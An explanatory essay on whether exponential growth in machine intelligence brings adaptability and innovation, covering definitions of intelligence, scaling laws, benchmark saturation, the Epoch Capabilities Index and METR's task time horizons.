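# Does exponential growth in machine intelligence bring adaptability and innovation? How the growth is measured, modelled and tested

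## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thought when people do it. Since the 1960s some scientists and inventors have argued that this ability will compound, with each gain making the next one easier or larger. People who accept the argument often also assume that machines whose intelligence grows this way will cope better with unfamiliar situations and produce more that is new and useful.

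Testing that assumption requires fixed definitions. Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, as scored by a stated measure. Adaptability is how well and how efficiently a system handles tasks or conditions unlike those in its training. Innovation is producing something both new and valuable to other people.

### Where the assumption comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be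 the last invention people would ever need to make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century (organism.earth, collected quotations from Good).

Good got much of this conclusion from his definition. He defined the machine as one that beats everyone at every intellectual activity, which includes handling unfamiliar problems and inventing, so he never had to argue that adaptability and innovation accompany intelligence. He was more careful when he compared people with existing machines. He wrote that the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and that man had it in imagination.

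The growth curve comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001). He argued that people use the best methods of one stage of technology to build the next, so technology's "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. In his account, people also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself, and when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

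These figures measure the price of computation. Kurzweil extended his argument to discovery and invention with a thought experiment, in which a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, also work a thousand times faster. For them, he wrote, one year "would be like a millennium". This assumes that discovery is proportional to the speed of thought, and he offered no measurement of the proportion. He did credit clever chip and computer design with part of the rise in speed per dollar, but that makes innovation a cause of faster computing and doesn't show that faster computing causes more innovation.

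Even the growth half of the argument had no formal treatment for decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observed that people often discussed smarter agents building still smarter agents, but nobody had modelled the process formally. People usually give no separate argument for the step from growth to adaptability and innovation.

### Some terms from machine learning

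A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, usually using a huge body of examples, until the function's outputs are good by some criterion. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to track than what the model can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level to superhuman machines, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, which means it has doubled about every six months.

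An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The word now mostly means a model that works through a task in many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and turns, and changing the harness can change the result even when the model stays the same. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates good systems from better ones.

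### Four claims in one

The philosopher David Thorstad took apart a neighbouring idea, the "singularity", in a useful way. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, required anyone who holds it to name a quantity, to say how that quantity grows and to say what break in history the growth would cause. The assumption about adaptability and innovation comes apart too, into four claims:

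- The growth claim: some quantity that deserves the name of machine intelligence grows exponentially.
- The adaptability claim: a higher level of that quantity brings greater adaptability.
- The innovation claim: a higher level of it brings more innovation.
- The speed claim: the pace of growth contributes something of its own, over and above the level reached.

Any of these could be true while the rest are false, and they call for different evidence.

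To support the claim of exponential growth, researchers need measurements of one named quantity over several years that show a constant doubling time. A common mistake is to measure growth in an input and report it as growth in an output. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. They leave open how much capability this growth produces. If every fixed step in capability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, capability rises by one step a year, which is linear growth. If capability is instead proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. The compute curve is the same in both cases, so it cannot show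 that capability grows exponentially.

Testing the adaptability claim means giving systems at several levels of capability tasks unlike those in their training. If the claim holds, the more capable systems should solve more of these unfamiliar tasks and need fewer examples, or less money, to do so. If scores rose on familiar tasks but stayed flat on unfamiliar ones, that would count heavily against the claim. If both rose, greater capability still might not be the cause of greater adaptability, since a developer with a larger budget may have paid to improve each separately.

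Innovation is harder to observe because, by definition, it must be valuable to others. A count of patents, papers or programs is evidence of innovation only if somebody outside the project uses them, builds on them, or checks them and finds them sound. Researchers also need to estimate what people would have produced without machine intelligence.

Even if machines do become more capable, there is serious reason to doubt that innovation will keep pace. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". Kelly (2017) pointed out that experiments on living cells take days, months or years to yield a result, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepted that simulation can speed science up, but argued that a simulation runs faster than its subject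 only by leaving something out, and that someone must still check it against the world in real time. Kelly's view leads to a different prediction from Kurzweil's thousand scientists. If Kelly is right, the gains from more capable machines should be largest where checking is quick, as in mathematics and software, and much smaller where each experiment takes a season.

The speed claim is the hardest of the four to test because, under steady exponential growth, the amount gained in a year is proportional to the level at the start of that year. A quantity that doubles annually gains 1 when it stands at 1, and 100 when it stands at 100. A single smooth series therefore cannot separate the effect of the level from the effect of the yearly gain. Useful evidence would have to come from periods when the growth rate changed, or from developers who reached the same level at different speeds. The effect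 of speed could also be negative, because people who get a new system every few months have less time to learn what the last one was good for.

### What counts as exponential

Exponential growth, in the strict sense, is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time never changes, though in ordinary speech "exponential" means fast. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and doubles every d years, its value after t years is Q₀ × 2^(t/d). Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time shrinks. An extreme case is hyperbolic growth, where the value is Q₀ / (1 − t/T) and grows without limit as t approaches the finite date T. Sigmoid or logistic growth looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling.

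In the table every quantity starts at 1 in year 0. The parameters are illustrative.

| Growth | Formula | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling yearly | 2^t | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential | 2^(t + 0.1t²) | 2.1 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 48.5 | 181 | 776 |
| Hyperbolic, with T = 6 | 1 / (1 − t/6) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no finite value |
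| Sigmoid, with a ceiling of 100 | 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 |

For three years the sigmoid stays within 7% of the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 10 the exponential has reached 1,024 and the sigmoid 91. The hyperbolic curve is the slowest of the four until shortly before it goes to infinity. Its first doubling takes three years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A short run of early data is therefore consistent with very different futures.

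Calling growth exponential also doesn't specify its rate. Thorstad calculated that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, that would take twenty years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. In Kurzweil's law, doubling times fall, so growth is super-exponential and the law is a stronger claim than the phrase "exponential growth" conveys.

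Thorstad uses world population as an example of rapid growth that later slowed. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growing exponentially or even faster for much of that time, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Two definitions of intelligence

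The growth claim can be tested only if intelligence is defined as a quantity. Two definitions from AI research matter most here, and they differ in what counts as greater intelligence.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions that experts had given of human intelligence, extracted what those had in common and turned it into mathematics. Their picture has two parts, an agent and an environment, which take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one head succeeds half the time, and with fair coins nothing does better. The intelligence of an agent is then:

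Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that the rewards in each add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
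- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about a millionth.

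Legg and Hutter justified the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but intelligence tests count only 10 as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the definition. The dispute matters because a different weighting could rank the same agents differently.

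Υ cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no V exceeds 1. Intelligence on this scale may therefore grow exponentially for a while, but its growth must eventually slow. The ceiling may lie far above human level, so the slowing need not come soon. Nobody can track Υ directly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use the score in 2026, but as a hypothetical measure that gives the idea of a continuum of intelligence a formal basis.

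In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the software engineer François Chollet (2019) objected to measuring performance alone and defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His definition takes four things into account: the scope of tasks, the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience (the data and practice it gets) and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same priors and reach equal skill on the same tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

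Chollet's reason is that developers can push a system to almost any score on a given task if they have unlimited training data or build in enough knowledge. The score then reflects the data and knowledge they supplied. Chess shows why this misleads people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the skill is good evidence of a wider ability to learn. But a chess program may have acquired its skill in a way that is of no use for anything else.

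Chollet also distinguished levels of generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones. Local generalization means coping with new examples of a known task, such as an image classifier sorting unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole domain, including situations the designers didn't foresee. A domestic robot would have it if it could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task. Chollet argued that tests of broad or extreme generalization must use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, because the developers may otherwise have solved them in advance. He built the ARC benchmark on this principle.

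One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts his definition too. The speaker does not believe that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though he finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

Both definitions make the adaptability claim almost true by stipulation. Legg and Hutter called flexibility a defining characteristic of intelligence. In their example, if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. An agent cannot score well across every computable environment without learning in unfamiliar ones. However, Υ is a weighted sum, so an agent could raise its score by gaining in simple environments while losing in complicated ones. Chollet's definition brings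 the claim even closer to being true by stipulation, since learning new things efficiently is close to what adaptability means.

Published growth curves, however, plot benchmark scores or quantities derived from them. None plots Υ, and few plot skill-acquisition efficiency. A higher benchmark score does not by definition imply greater adaptability. It may come from better learning, from more training data that resembles the test, or from both, and only further tests can tell which. An argument therefore fails if it takes its growth rate from benchmarks but relies on a definition of intelligence for adaptability. Neither Υ nor skill-acquisition efficiency settles the innovation claim, because neither requires that anyone else find the output valuable.

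### Kelly's objection

Kelly doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can be plotted. He described it as a complex of many kinds of cognition, each its own continuum, and so considered the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and calculators outdo everyone, but only at arithmetic. He wrote that no one can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla in the correct order, even though people picture intelligence as a ladder with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and machines about to climb past.

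Kelly added that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, only in the resources that people devote to producing it. When he asked Kurzweil, who proposed the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil conceded that each further level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so levels accumulate linearly. So on Kurzweil's own account, the claim of exponential growth is true of the effort behind each level of ability but false of ability measured in levels. Kelly was writing in 2017, when he reported that the experts he asked agreed they had no metric for intelligence. Researchers have since built several candidates, so the lack of evidence he described no longer counts for much by itself, though this does not affect his point about dimensions.

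*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a machine could be more intelligent than a person even if intelligence has many dimensions. It compares intelligence with playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, so it is meaningful to call them better at the position. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being superior in every dimension, and it would probably get there gradually, one dimension after another. A reader commented that the component skills of a center fielder are well known, and asked whether anyone understands those of intelligence as well.

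The reply answers the charge of "meaningless", but it does not support the growth claim. Superiority in every dimension ranks two systems only when one is better in all of them. It cannot rank machines against people at present, because the Princeton post describes each as ahead at some things. Even when it can rank two systems, it does not measure how far apart they are. "Twice as intelligent" and a doubling time both require a single number, and anyone who reports such a number has already decided how much each kind of ability should count and has to defend that choice.

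## Choosing a scale for capability

Expressing capability as a single number requires a unit as well as a set of weights. Work can be counted in hours, but capability has no natural or agreed unit.

A claim of exponential growth needs a scale on which "twice as much" has a meaning. An ordinal scale, such as a league table, gives only an order. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the rise from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the rise from 2°C to 3°C. But zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or seconds, has a true zero, and it is the only one of the three that can support a claim of exponential growth. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measurement in AI, argues that existing scores, read as measures of capability, give little more than an order. Someone who gets six maths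 questions in ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

Changing the scale can turn one kind of growth into another. If a score x rises by one point a year, then 2^x doubles every year, yet both scales rank systems in the same order. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends on the scale as well as the system. The main candidates for a scale are the inputs to a system, its score on one benchmark, and an index that combines many benchmarks.

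### Training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. This is slightly faster than the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues reported. Compute has a true zero and an undisputed unit, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

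How much a model improves with the extra compute is a separate question, and the best-known answer concerns prediction error. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

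In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of compute:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, used as efficiently as possible. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, lowering it by 11%. A year of fivefold growth in compute lowers the loss by about 8%. Halving the loss requires 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, which would take 8.6 years at that rate.

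Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their formula for the loss includes a floor of 1.69, for the part of text that no model can predict. If a developer divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss above that floor shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15). For their own model, Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Five years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 3,125 and cut that excess to about 0.07, lowering the total loss by 9%, to 1.76.

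We can't tell from the formula whether 9% is a little or a lot. Loss is a good ratio scale for prediction, but nobody knows how to convert it into capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss with human reaction time, which correlates weakly with intelligence, although nobody thinks a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as clever. The scaling laws show only that prediction improves steadily as compute grows.

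### Single benchmark scores

A benchmark score is closer to what people want to know, but it has a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. By then Epoch had corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, though the corrections could hardly explain most of the gap.

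The score rose almost twentyfold, from 5% to 97.6%, doubling about every 3.3 months on average. It cannot double again because the maximum is 100%. The share of wrong answers fell about fortyfold, from 95% to 2.4%. The odds of a right answer rose more than 700-fold, from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1. These figures are all correct descriptions of the change in test results, but none of them measures the increase in mathematical ability.

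*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores on most benchmarks follow a rough S-shape as models improve, so they barely separate models at either end. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A curve that flattens near 100% is therefore no evidence that the systems have stopped improving.

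*A benchmark is a sensor*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, connects benchmarks with the finding from educational testing that a question measures ability most precisely in people whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the standard model, the information a question yields is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. This information is greatest when p is 50%, and falls to about a tenth of that at 97.6%, on a saturated benchmark. Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, rose 30 percentage points in one year.

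Even in the middle of the range, the value of a percentage point depends on the task. An autopilot that gives the correct input 95% of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 5% of its attempts would already be transformative, and raising that rate would matter less.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

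The choice of score once led researchers to disagree about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and the trend in the smaller models doesn't predict it. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Small versions of GPT-3 almost always got it wrong, but the success rate rose sharply at about 13 billion adjustable parameters.

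Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric had created the jump. Arithmetic benchmarks usually give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole n-token answer right with probability p^n. The table shows how the score changes as p rises steadily.

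| Chance of getting one token right | Five-token answer entirely right | Ten-token answer entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

The first column rises smoothly, while the last stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, most of the abruptness disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large set of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They deliberately produced the same effect in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

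Wei's critics showed that a smooth scale and an abrupt one can both describe the same model accurately, which removes the main reason for thinking that something abrupt happens inside it. Strict marking is still reasonable, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to anyone who needs the correct answer. For that person, the model's usefulness really did jump. Which scale matters therefore depends on what the user needs.

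### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A researcher who wants a long record of progress has to connect benchmarks that different generations of models took. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the basic reason why averaging will not do: a total score depends on the benchmark and the system together, so it is no estimate of what the system can do. School examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils at the same time. Ho and colleagues applied the idea to AI, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It starts from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

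score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how fast scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, the current name of Chollet's benchmark.

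None of the three parameters is known in advance, so the fitting procedure finds the values that together best reproduce all the scores. It needs some models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose, for simplicity, that every slope is 1. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. By the formula, A's capability is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is 2 units above A's. Both models are now on the same scale, although B was never tested on the easy benchmark.

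Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives an uncertainty range for each estimate. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

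The formula depends only on the difference C_m − D_b, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5's capability is therefore 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19% higher on the second. Epoch AI itself warns that absolute ECI values are meaningless, and a doubling time calculated from them would be meaningless too.

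The table gives some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The two models that fix the scale have no interval.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
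| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals of the last two models overlap almost entirely, so the index can't be used to tell with any confidence which is better. The longer trend is much clearer. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since then. When Epoch separated the models by type in the September data, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

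Progress on this scale is close to a straight line, even though compute grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe, and assumed that capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows by a given factor. On their average estimate, five times the compute adds 0.27 of their units, or about 6 ECI points. The estimate is rough because the three families gave quite different values.

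### What the index assumes

Epoch says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. Under the S-shaped formula, going from 27% to 50% counts as one step and going from 27% to 88% counts as three, but those distances come from the formula and were not observed. Ho and colleagues tried a curve made of straight lines instead, and it fitted the data equally well.

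The essay concedes that the exact curve makes little difference to the broad picture in practice, but it raises a more serious objection about the benchmarks. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and from 2024 they produced a great many in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as reasoning models arrived. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The change of pace in 2024 may therefore come partly from the change in benchmarks.

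The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive, which seems right. A steeper slope could be a true property of the newer tests, in which case the formula handles it correctly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found no acceleration on WeirdML alone, which fits the essay's account. It also fits Epoch's explanation that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and that developers hadn't aimed their recent training at such conditions.

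### One factor or many

A single index is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 across categories. Some of this agreement arises simply because models improve over time. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so two benchmarks that cover many years of models will rank them similarly whatever they measure.

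Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further by using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, which is what a general ability would produce. A second, smaller component was on the borderline of statistical significance. It was higher for models that are good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

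Half is a large share for one factor, though less than the phrase "general capability" suggests. The index reproduces individual results better. Ho and colleagues report that, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts on average for 81% of the variation, although those scores were also used to fit it. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

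The cause of the common factor matters a great deal for adaptability. Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on every task, including untested ones. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not by itself produce outstanding mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' spending on industry-specific training data.

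If the contingent account is right, a rising ECI shows that models have improved at the kinds of task that developers worked on, but gives little reason to expect improvement at other kinds. Epoch suggests testing this by finding an unusual task that was not in the models' training and checking whether the ECI predicts their scores on it. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

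### A straight line and a four-month doubling

The time horizon measures capability as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with a stated probability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam (2026) reports a rule of thumb that, for the models in METR's sample, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. Ho and colleagues fitted a similar relation between their index and METR's horizons, which gives about 4.5 points per doubling when converted to the current scale.

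If ECI rises 15 points a year, Naam's figure implies a doubling every four months. The table follows an imaginary series of models at that pace, starting from an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of one hour. It also shows compute, which grows fivefold a year, and the expected score on a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | Compute | ECI | Yearly growth in ECI | 80% time horizon | Benchmark score |
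|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | – | 1 hour | 12% |
| 1 | 5 | 165 | 10% | 8 hours | 38% |
| 2 | 25 | 180 | 9% | 64 hours | 73% |
| 3 | 125 | 195 | 8% | 512 hours | 92% |

Every row describes one set of models. In the ECI column, the gains are steady, but their percentage growth is falling. The benchmark score is already flattening, while the time horizon is growing eightfold a year. The word "linear" can also mislead. In its study of acceleration, Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so a straight line there means exponential growth, and a curve that bends upwards means growth faster than exponential.

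There is a reasonable case for preferring hours. Time has a true zero, and employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long may well be worth more. Treating the time horizon as proportional to capability is harder to justify. METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues is implausible. On the 80% horizon, the update added only 40% as much as all previous progress, so the result also depends on the chosen success rate.

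The essay suggests that the horizon rises so fast because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child, an ordinary adult and a doctoral student in mathematics might differ by factors of thousands in the time they need for the same problem, but few people would say that their abilities differ by that much. If so, steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in hours, and the exponential would reflect human working time more than the machines themselves. The essay admits that time may instead be the true measure, and that our sense of ability may compress it, much as the ear compresses loudness. Benchmark results cannot settle which view is right.

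The growth claim can therefore be tested for a named quantity, such as the time horizon on METR's tasks, but not for capability in general. Some published arguments infer growth in general capability from growth in a named quantity without justifying the inference. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from a time horizon that doubles every seven months and conclude that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year, and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They question whether the trend applies to real-world tasks, but their multiples assume that capability is proportional to task length. On the ECI, at five points per doubling of the time horizon, the same six years would add about 51 points.

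## Measuring how long a task a system can complete

A time horizon is measured in human working time, though people often mistake it for the time a system can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its estimates. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

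### Collecting the tasks and timing people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. To repeat it, a researcher first needs tasks that range from seconds to many hours. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170:

- 66 single steps from a programmer's work, which take between one second and 30 seconds
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take between one minute and 30 hours
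- 7 tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of eight hours

One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every answer.

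Some tasks are variants of one another, and a large family of variants could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The next step is to find out how long each task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This calculation leaves out failed attempts, although people failed almost half of their 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The researchers estimated the lengths of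 21 tasks for which they had no usable time.

### Running the models and fitting a curve

A model needs a harness to attempt these tasks. METR tests harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes whatever causes spurious failures before running the model on the main set. Kwa and colleagues made about eight attempts per task with each model. METR now makes six, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

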